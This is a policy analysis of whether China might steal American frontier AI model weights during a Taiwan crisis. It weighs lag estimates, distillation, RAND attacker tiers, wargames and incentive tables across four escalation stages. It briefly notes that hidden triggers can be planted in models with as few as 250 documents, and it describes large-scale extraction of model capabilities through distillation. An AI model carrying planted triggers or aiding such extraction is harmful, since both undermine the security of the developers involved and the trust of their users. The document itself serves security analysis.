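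CAISI and the British institute both assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro but disagree about whether the gap is growing. Much of the disagreement may come from their choice of tests.

The House committees concluded that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. Zhipu's model suggests a lead of about five months, which is not very different. If China had stolen Mythos Preview when it appeared, it might have gained about that much time before a Chinese model could do similar work, at least in building exploits. The comparison comes from a single developer that the committees do not name in their foreword, so the true figure could easily be a few months more or less.

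Most of these estimates are also backward-looking. The analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that a "gap" usually means how long ago the United States had a model as good as China's best today. A thief would care more about how long China will need to match today's best American model. That is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast. It might take well over six months if a chip shortage slows China down, or only a few weeks if a Chinese company has a better model nearly ready.

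Outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use. An American company may have a better model that it has not released, and stealing it would save China more time than the published estimates suggest.

### Putting the copy to work

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), someone with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to use them. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights. It put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a billion tokens would cost less than $5,000. Newer models may cost more, but the expense would hardly stop a government.

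Chinese companies also have experience with very large models. The start-up Moonshot released one with about 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side*. China could therefore probably run a stolen model on a modest scale fairly soon.

Running the stolen model on a large scale would be harder. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. The two estimates presumably count different chips, or the same chips at different dates. On either estimate, an American government with the same model could run many more copies of it than China could.

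A crisis might also cut off some of the computing power China uses now, though chips already in China would keep working. Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, and Washington could press those countries to end the rentals.

The PLA would then have to decide whether to trust the model. Lohn notes that Chinese authorities worry about AI systems that carry their designers' views or contain hidden triggers, and that researchers have planted triggers with as few as 250 documents. Commanders would want to test a stolen American model at length before letting it help direct a landing. Hackers could be less cautious, because they can check whether an exploit works and lose little if it doesn't. Hacking is therefore the use most likely to be ready during a crisis.

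A stolen copy used this way could also lose value quickly. The original developer would still have the model, and defenders could use it to find and repair the same flaws. Lohn warns that repairs often take a long time to reach the systems that need them, so China would have some time to exploit the flaws. But it would receive no further improvements from the developer. China could modify the copy itself, as Toner points out, though it would have fewer chips than the developer and know less about how the model was trained.

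### What four months would be worth

Suppose China would need six months to match the best American model on its own, and two months to put a stolen copy into service. A theft today would then give China a model of that quality at most four months sooner than developing its own.

The time saved by the theft is the lag minus the time needed to deploy the copy. If deployment takes two months, the theft saves two months with a lag of four and six months with a lag of eight. If deployment takes longer than the lag, the theft saves no time. The calculation assumes that China could use its own model as soon as it was finished, perhaps because the model replaced an earlier version in systems already built for it. If the Chinese model also took two months to deploy, the theft would save the full lag.

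The crisis might end before China could use the stolen weights. If putting them to use took two months, weights stolen on the first day would not help in a six-week crisis, but China could use them for the last three months of a five-month blockade.

A stolen copy would match the best American model on the day of the theft. American developers would then have two more months to improve on that model before China put its copy into service, so the copy would not put China ahead of the United States. It could make a larger difference against Taiwan if Taiwan had no access to the original or could not use it as quickly.

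The four months become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose any country with a model this good can do research k times as fast as before. The United States speeds up at once, China with the copy after two months, and China without it after six. The table shows China's lag from month six onwards, in months of progress at the old speed.

| Speed of research (k) | Lag without the theft | Lag with the theft | What the theft saves |
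|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

At double speed, American developers make 12 months' worth of progress in the six months China needs to reach the same starting point by itself. With the stolen copy, China starts two months late and is four months' worth of progress behind. The theft still saves four calendar months in every row, but those months represent more progress as research gets faster.

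The example favors China by assuming that both countries speed up equally. AI research needs chips to run experiments, so a country with fewer chips would gain less from the same model. If the stolen copy only doubled the pace of China's research while the pace of US research quadrupled, China would fall further behind every month.

Faster research also raises the value of a theft more in a long rivalry than in a short crisis. A Chinese leader thinking only about the next six weeks would find little in the table useful. But if he thought the United States was about to gain a permanent lead, he might see the theft as urgent whether or not there was a crisis over Taiwan.

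### Cheaper routes to the same capability

China already gets some of the benefit of American models through distillation. In the form that worries American companies, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often distil their own models legitimately. CNAS (2026) calls distillation adversarial when someone extracts capabilities on a large scale, through unauthorised access, to build models for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction.

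Toner says Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of more than 151 million exchanges in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which the White House complained of such campaigns.

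On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber agency CISA issued a joint advisory that called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI, CyberScoop reported. The agencies named six companies and said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

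It is less clear how much distillation helps. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. It also cites an estimate that distillation closes about half of the gap between Chinese and American models, which would fit the observed lag of six and a half months. But talented staff and better engineering could explain the same difference. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation helps but thinks that people have oversold it and that it is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Toner also doubts that it is the main factor. The agencies' phrase describes how much effort Chinese companies put into distillation, which is weaker evidence of how much they gain from it.

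If distillation works well, China has less need to steal weights, but only while it can query the American model. It cannot distil a model that the developer keeps to itself. In a crisis, American companies might also block suspicious customers more aggressively, which would make theft more attractive by cutting off the alternative. Even successful distillation would give China less than theft because, as Toner notes, it cannot reproduce a whole model. Stolen weights would save China the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training.

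Know-how is another substitute, and people have already stolen some. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it developed its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google employee, of economic espionage. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips.

A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warns that stolen know-how could save an adversary years of work, and that companies find it harder to protect than weights (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, learning everything American researchers had discovered in six months would be like having about 1.7 times as many chips. That would help but would not make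 up for a shortage of five to one or worse. China would also have to train a new model before it benefited, which might take longer than the crisis.

China's own models may be the strongest alternative to stolen American ones. A Chinese service choosing between Zhipu's latest model and a stolen American one would have to ask which Taiwanese or American targets only the stolen model could handle. Some probably exist, because frontier models have improved since Mythos Preview. But the stolen model would be decisive only if those targets included something that mattered to the outcome, such as the systems the American military would use to move its forces. Ordinary targets would not make it decisive, because Chinese hackers have entered those for years without AI.

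### What is publicly known about attempts on weights

RAND divides attackers into five categories by operational capacity (OC). The most capable, OC5, covers the few operations that the leading cyber powers treat as their highest priorities. For these, RAND envisages up to about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known. They work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access their state has built up over decades. In 2024 RAND thought developers could not yet protect an internet-connected model against such an attacker, and that the necessary defences might take five years to develop and install.

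The OC5 category describes what a state could do if it wanted the weights badly enough, and is not evidence that China has made such an effort. An OC5 operation also takes a long time, so a government that began one when a crisis broke out would probably be too late.

Few thefts of model weights have become public, according to Alper's French-language Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. RAND counted one or arguably two cases by 2024 in which a leading model had leaked permanently, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak appears to have been the work of a foreign government, and nobody seems to have shown publicly that China has stolen a frontier model's weights.

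In April 2026, two Republican senators wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, the former White House official Frank Cilluffo said that if you were China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". Defense One's report on the hearing, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), mentions distillation and stolen data on military aircraft, but not stolen weights.

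On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for details of their defences and of every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights. The letters suggest that even a senior member of the committee did not have a full account of earlier attempts.

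The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A successful thief would keep quiet, and a company that discovered a theft might do the same to protect its reputation. The lack of a case is somewhat better evidence that China has not used a stolen model in a way that revealed the theft.

### Why leaders might believe in a decisive prize

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case that AI could give a state a decisive advantage. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might be able to dominate all the others, and that its rivals would therefore try to sabotage its projects before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

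Their argument is mainly about sabotage, but a government that accepted it would also have a reason to steal a rival's model weights. Sabotage only slows the rival, whereas a stolen copy might let the government keep up. Such a government corresponds to the leader in the worked example who expects k to be large and fears being two years behind.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions the comparison between advanced AI and nuclear weapons. The effects of a nuclear bomb are roughly known, but nobody knows which AI model, if any, would let one state dominate the rest, or whether its rivals would recognise it in time. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) considers when a state might attack a rival's AI programme. The temptation depends largely on how far leaders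 expect the balance of power to shift, and whether they think they can prevent the shift without unacceptable harm to their own state. Theft is a milder step than an attack, so leaders might take it when they are less sure of these judgements, but they would have to answer much the same questions.

Chinese leaders may not see a small lead in AI as decisive. Lohn warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on having the most advanced model. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while China is trying to get its cheaper models used as widely as possible. China blocks American AI services, and when Washington allowed sales of some advanced chips, Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. If Chinese leaders thought a lead of a few months would be decisive, they would probably have let their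 companies buy the chips.

But Lohn was describing peacetime policy, and he thinks China's reasons for stealing AI are growing. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that shortages of capital, talent and chips were pushing China towards illegitimate methods. According to Just Security, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. China could pursue that goal without believing in superintelligence.

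American politicians may also be persuading Beijing that stolen weights would be decisive. DW, a German broadcaster, reports that Washington expects whoever controls the most advanced AI to dominate militarily for years. Khanna wrote that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click by stealing the weights of an advanced model. The lag estimates do not support that claim, because the stolen model would immediately start to become outdated and the Americans would still have far more chips. But a Chinese official seeking approval for the theft could still cite Khanna's letter.

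On the evidence up to late 2026, stolen weights would probably not decide a Taiwan crisis that lasted a few weeks. They could plausibly look decisive to leaders who expected a long confrontation and believed that an unreleased American model could help them break into military networks that no Chinese model could. They might also look decisive to leaders who thought AI research was about to accelerate sharply, although that belief would justify stealing them before any crisis began.

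A war over Taiwan could make the stolen weights more valuable. Taiwan's TSMC runs most of the world's most advanced chip factories. If the fighting stopped them, the United States could still train new models on the chips it already had, but China might need much longer than six months to train a model as good as the stolen one.

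## How willing China might be to be caught at each stage of a Taiwan crisis

A Chinese leader who believed that stolen weights could be decisive would still have to decide when to steal them. Suppose his intelligence service already has an access to an American frontier developer. It thinks it could copy an unreleased model, but expects the Americans to notice within days and blame China. Whether he should approve the attempt depends on how far the confrontation over Taiwan has gone:

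- ordinary tension, such as that of late 2026
- an acute crisis
- a blockade of Taiwan, or limited fighting, while the United States stays out
- open war between China and the United States

This analysis is based on incentives and is not a forecast. No government is known to have faced this choice, and outsiders can only guess how Beijing would make it.

### Ordinary tension

In late 2026 China had much to lose from a public quarrel with Washington. President Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November for the third time that year. Their earlier meetings had produced a $30 billion tariff-reduction framework and a trade truce lasting until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI technology just before the November meeting. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump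 As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop a spiral of export controls. The theft of a frontier model would give American officials who wanted more controls a strong argument for them.

Discovery would also endanger the AI talks that the two governments announced in September. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China listed the talks in the same eight-point consensus as the tariff cuts (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*),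 so a rupture over AI might damage the trade deal too.

The talks alone do not seem valuable enough to stop China from stealing an AI model. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reports that Beijing's account of the November meeting contained no binding AI agreement. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's systems, or an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, thought it could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protected sensitive information. A theft would undermine the trust this requires. China would also find it awkward to report an accident caused by the stolen model, because an honest report might reveal where the model came from.

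The muted American reaction to the F5 intrusion suggests that the penalty for a theft in peacetime might be moderate. China's stronger reason to hold back is that its access will probably last. Because nobody is searching especially hard, its intelligence service can wait for a quieter opportunity or a better model, and a noisy theft would make it lose that chance. A leader who expected AI research to accelerate sharply soon would have more to lose by waiting, but he would still prefer to steal the weights unnoticed.

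### An acute crisis

Waiting becomes riskier in a crisis because both sides search their networks harder for intruders. A state that still lacked access to a target network would probably be too late to gain it, as Buchanan and Cunningham argue about sophisticated cyberattacks in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*.

A crisis makes an advantage over the United States more valuable to China, but a stolen model would take time to provide one. Stealing it therefore makes sense only if China's leaders expect the confrontation to last that long.

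The United States has not yet decided whether to fight, and discovering a major theft might influence that decision. Of the reactions that Buchanan and Cunningham consider, holding back seems the most likely after a theft from a company, since bombing China would not recover the weights. But the Americans might not be sure that theft was the only purpose. Buchanan and Cunningham note that investigators could take an intrusion's timing as a clue to its intent, particularly if it began during the crisis or just before. If the intrusion was easy to discover, investigators might also infer that the intruder meant to use it immediately and had not bothered to hide. A hurried theft could have both features and look like the start of a wider attack.

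Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2025) are less worried about escalation. In *Setting the Stage*, they say research has consistently found no increase in escalation risk from cyber campaigns during ordinary competition, unless the campaigns target an opponent's nuclear forces. That conclusion applies better to peacetime than to a crisis. They are also not neutral, since they want the United States to run more such campaigns and Goldman works for the NSA and Cyber Command.

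A crisis would do most to increase China's willingness to be caught if Beijing concluded that the United States would fight whatever China did. China would then have no American neutrality to preserve, its trade with the United States would probably collapse anyway, and it might soon lose its access to the networks it had compromised.

If China is planning a surprise attack, however, a discovered theft could spoil it. According to Fischerkeller and colleagues, Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, thinks China's best strategy is to seize important territory quickly while avoiding the main American forces. That strategy depends on surprise. Small Wars Journal contrasts Russia's cyberattacks before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which gave early warning, with Israel's apparent decision in June 2025 to wait nearly a week after its first air strikes on Iran before launching a major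 cyberattack. If China were preparing to invade, it might also postpone the theft to avoid giving early warning.

### A blockade or limited fighting without the United States

Once China is blockading Taiwan, keeping the United States out is probably worth more to it than any stolen model. Carson explains secrecy in Korea by the fear of a wider war, and that explanation applies strongly here.

China would have much less reason for restraint towards Taiwan. Thorne and Haver's *From Coercion to Invasion* quotes a PLA textbook's instructions for a blockading force to infiltrate enemy networks, steal intelligence and paralyse command systems. Taiwan would know who was responsible, so China might accept almost certain exposure there while ordering its hackers to take fewer risks in California.

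Sanctions might weaken that restraint. If Washington imposed every sanction it could in the first week of a blockade, the theft would add little to China's economic punishment. But Beijing would still have to consider whether the theft might make the United States more likely to send its navy.

A blockade lasting several months would give China time to use stolen weights. But a noisy theft would probably end its access to the developer, which China might prefer to keep using for espionage, for example to learn how American defenders were using the developer's models.

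### Open war with the United States

Open war would remove most of China's reasons for caution. China could no longer hope to keep the United States neutral, and the truce and the AI talks would probably have collapsed. The main remaining danger would be retaliation against targets that both sides had so far left alone. Buchanan and Cunningham list destroying an enemy's cyber forces as one possible purpose of a military response, and the data centres running a stolen model could also be targets. If the two countries were trying to keep the war away from their own territory, that risk could still make China cautious.

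By then, stealing the weights is least likely to succeed. American developers would presumably have tightened their security, and China would have lost many of its network footholds. A war that ended within two months would also leave no time to use the weights. Sabotage can work much faster. In CSIS's simulation *Red Kraken*, an AI agent playing China attacked American ports and logistics to delay mobilisation. The simulation measured success mainly by the time China gained, rather than by permanent damage. But the agent drew on published studies, including CSIS's own, so its choices partly reflect what American analysts already expected China to do.

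China might get more from disrupting an AI developer than from copying its model, particularly if American defenders depended on that model every day. A long war would make the copy more attractive, especially if fighting had stopped Taiwan's chip factories.

### Comparing the four stages

A rough calculation shows why China's willingness to be caught need not rise steadily. The prize is the number of months in which the stolen model gives China an advantage, multiplied by what each month is worth. The expected penalty is an 80% chance of blame multiplied by the cost of being blamed. The value of waiting is what China gives up by using the access now. The theft is worth attempting if

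prize > (expected penalty + value of waiting) ÷ chance of success

The numbers below are invented, and only the pattern matters. In this example, ordinary tension and the acute crisis leave four useful months, a five-month blockade leaves three, and a three-month war leaves one. A useful month is worth 5 in ordinary tension, 10 in a crisis, 15 in a blockade and 20 in open war.

| Stage | Chance of success | Prize | Expected penalty | Value of waiting | Prize needed |
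|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tension | 50% | 20 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Acute crisis | 40% | 40 | 20 | 3 | 58 |
| Blockade, United States neutral | 30% | 45 | 24 | 2 | 87 |
| Open war with the United States | 20% | 20 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

On these numbers, China should attempt the theft only in open war. The theft would be worth most during the blockade, but that is also when it would have to be worth most to justify the risk. China's willingness to be caught therefore falls over the first three stages and rises sharply in the fourth.

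A few changes in what Chinese leaders believe would reverse some of these results:

- If they are sure during the crisis that the United States will fight anyway, the expected penalty might fall from 20 to 4. The prize needed drops to about 18, and the theft is worth attempting.
- If they expect the war to last at least six months, the prize in open war rises from 20 to 80. That makes a long war the strongest case for the theft.
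- If they put the chance of blame at 30% instead of 80%, a theft in the crisis needs a prize of only about 26, and they would go ahead.

China could plausibly underestimate the risk of being caught. Thorne and Haver report that Chinese military textbooks describe cyberattacks as exceedingly difficult to attribute. The most recent of those books is from 2020, and American agencies have publicly blamed China for large operations since then, so planners may know better by now. But a service that wants approval for an operation has a reason to present the risk as small.

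### How Americans react in wargames

Those penalties depend on Washington's response. Pusztaszeri and Harding, with colleagues at CSIS, ran three wargames in which senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet-level officials. Each group faced a deadly cyberattack on the United States during a foreign crisis, with Russia, China or Iran as the opponent.

In the China game, Beijing ordered a quarantine of Taiwan and disrupted American military communications. While the United States was mobilising, an attack on a Chicago water plant poisoned thousands and killed some. Intelligence agencies had little confidence about who was responsible. One participant wanted to wait for better evidence, but the move against Taiwan seemed to reduce the group's doubts. Doubts about attribution held participants back more in the Russia game, where it was least certain.

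This suggests that China could not count on uncertainty to protect it in a Taiwan crisis. Explaining that the operation was only a theft might not help either. Most participants in all three games thought the attacker's intent did not matter, though they were discussing attacks that had killed people.

Other results suggest a smaller penalty than the one in the worked example. The players were mainly concerned about Taiwan, which they mentioned 50 times, while they mentioned Chicago 11 times. They agreed that some response in cyberspace was necessary, but several worried that China would treat attacks on its own territory as a serious escalation. A theft that killed nobody might receive even less attention than the poisoned water. Washington might add it to a long list of grievances and continue to debate whether to defend Taiwan.

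CSIS ran only one game per opponent and varied the number of deaths and the certainty of attribution along with the opponent, so the games cannot show which of the three made the difference. None of the games involved a theft.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on whether threats can prevent cyber operations, with 1,090 players in 394 games of Tantalus. Players chose an action, heard any threats from their opponents, and could then change their minds before acting, so the researchers could see when a threat had stopped an attack. Threats of punishment were as effective against planned cyber operations as against conventional attacks. Threats to retaliate by hacking worked less well than nuclear threats. Players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyber operation, apparently because they thought such operations were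 inevitable.

The result is encouraging for deterrence, but the players may not have behaved as heads of government would. The designers had released the game to the public, according to Sandia Lab News (2024), the newsletter of the American laboratory that developed it. Booth and Reddie acknowledge the general problem of applying game results to real decisions.

A successful theft could create a different danger if Chinese leaders expected too much from the stolen model and took risks elsewhere. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game in which 580 players in 115 teams faced a crisis involving cyber and nuclear weapons. The riskiest behaviour came from overconfidence in a cyber exploit rather than fear of being vulnerable to one. The game concerned nuclear forces, so the comparison is loose.

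### How far the comparison with Russia holds

Russia's attack on Viasat did its damage before anyone could expose it, but stolen weights would provide most of their value later. If the developer discovered the theft the next day, the United States would have the two months assumed earlier to repair software flaws and cut off access to rented chips. Exposure would therefore reduce China's gain as well as bring a penalty, so a Chinese leader has more reason to fear it than the Russian planners did.

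Russia had also chosen the day of its invasion. It knew when its cyber access would be most useful and could expect its relations with the West to collapse then anyway. In a Taiwan crisis that began by accident, Chinese leaders would not know how long it would last or whether it would lead to war. Russia's conduct in February 2022 is therefore a better guide to how China would act in a war it had already decided to fight than in a crisis it was still trying to control.

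Participants in CSIS's games saw much more economic leverage over China than over Russia. In the Russia game, they thought sanctions were largely exhausted, although one proposed cutting Russia off from the international financial system completely. In the China game, they recognised that using the leverage would hurt Americans too, and only a quarter mentioned economic measures in their written responses. China can also retaliate by restricting exports. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV. China therefore has more to lose than Russia did, but Washington may be more reluctant to impose economic penalties on it.

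The United States did not respond with force to the attack on Viasat, an American company, but that might give a Chinese planner only limited reassurance about stealing from an American developer. The Viasat attack was aimed at Ukraine, most of the damaged modems were in Europe, and Washington had already ruled out sending troops to fight. The theft would be aimed at the United States itself, while its leaders might still be deciding whether to go to war.

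Russia's military hackers were less restrained in Ukraine than in NATO countries, and China might likewise be less restrained in Taiwan than in the United States as long as the United States stayed out. Russia's record supports this part of the argument fairly well, but it provides little evidence about theft, because Russia's most conspicuous wartime operations were sabotage.

### Protection before the crisis

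American threats of sanctions or retaliation would be weakest once China thought a wider war was unavoidable. Washington could preserve some of their force by keeping penalties in reserve during a blockade and telling Beijing privately what would trigger them. The Tantalus results suggest such threats are worth making. But a retaliatory cyberattack might not be ready in time. In CSIS's Russia game, the cyber experts told the other participants that an attack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks to prepare.

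The developer's defences therefore have to be in place before the crisis. RAND allowed five years for the strongest protection, far longer than any warning a company is likely to get. In a crisis, a company can still tighten defences that already work, for example by letting fewer people and systems reach the weights, reducing outside connections and delaying launches. It would need to rehearse these steps, since rushed changes to a complicated network can cause new mistakes.

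Some developments could justify such measures for a limited time:

- China gives up benefits that it would otherwise risk losing. It might let the trade truce lapse, restore its mineral export bans and cancel the AI talks. Any one of these could be ordinary bargaining, but all of them together would suggest that Beijing had less to protect.
- Chinese leaders start preparing for American intervention, rather than trying to prevent it.
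- Hacking groups that have stayed hidden for years start taking obvious risks, or several developers find intruders at about the same time.
- A developer finishes a model well ahead of anything in China. This increases the prize even when Taiwan is quiet.

An absence of Chinese cyberattacks would not rule out an imminent attack on Taiwan. Small Wars Journal notes that no cyberattacks preceded Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, probably because Hamas wanted to keep it a surprise.

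Developers also need to avoid reacting to every alarm. Taiwan counted 40 joint patrols in 2025. If a company had tightened its security for a week after each one, and this had slowed its research by 10% during those weeks, it would have lost about four weeks of progress that year, nearly all of it to false alarms.

The slowdown caused by the measures might be easier to justify in a real crisis. A 10% slowdown lasting six months would set the company back about 18 days. In the earlier example, a successful theft reduced China's lag by four months. If the company cared only about that lag, and counted a month of its own lost progress the same as a one-month reduction in the lag, the measures would need to cut the chance of a theft by at least 15 percentage points to be worthwhile. It is unknown whether they would cut it by that much.

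The company would bear most of this cost, while much of the benefit would go to the country. A competitor that kept working at full speed could take its customers. Companies may therefore hesitate to act alone, which is a reason for the government to set the conditions in advance and apply them to every frontier developer.

Restricting access to a model could also weaken American defences elsewhere. If a developer has shared an unreleased model with other companies to help them fix their software, cutting them off would protect the weights but stop that work just as Chinese hackers became more active. The developer would need to decide beforehand which companies should keep access in a crisis and how to protect their connections.
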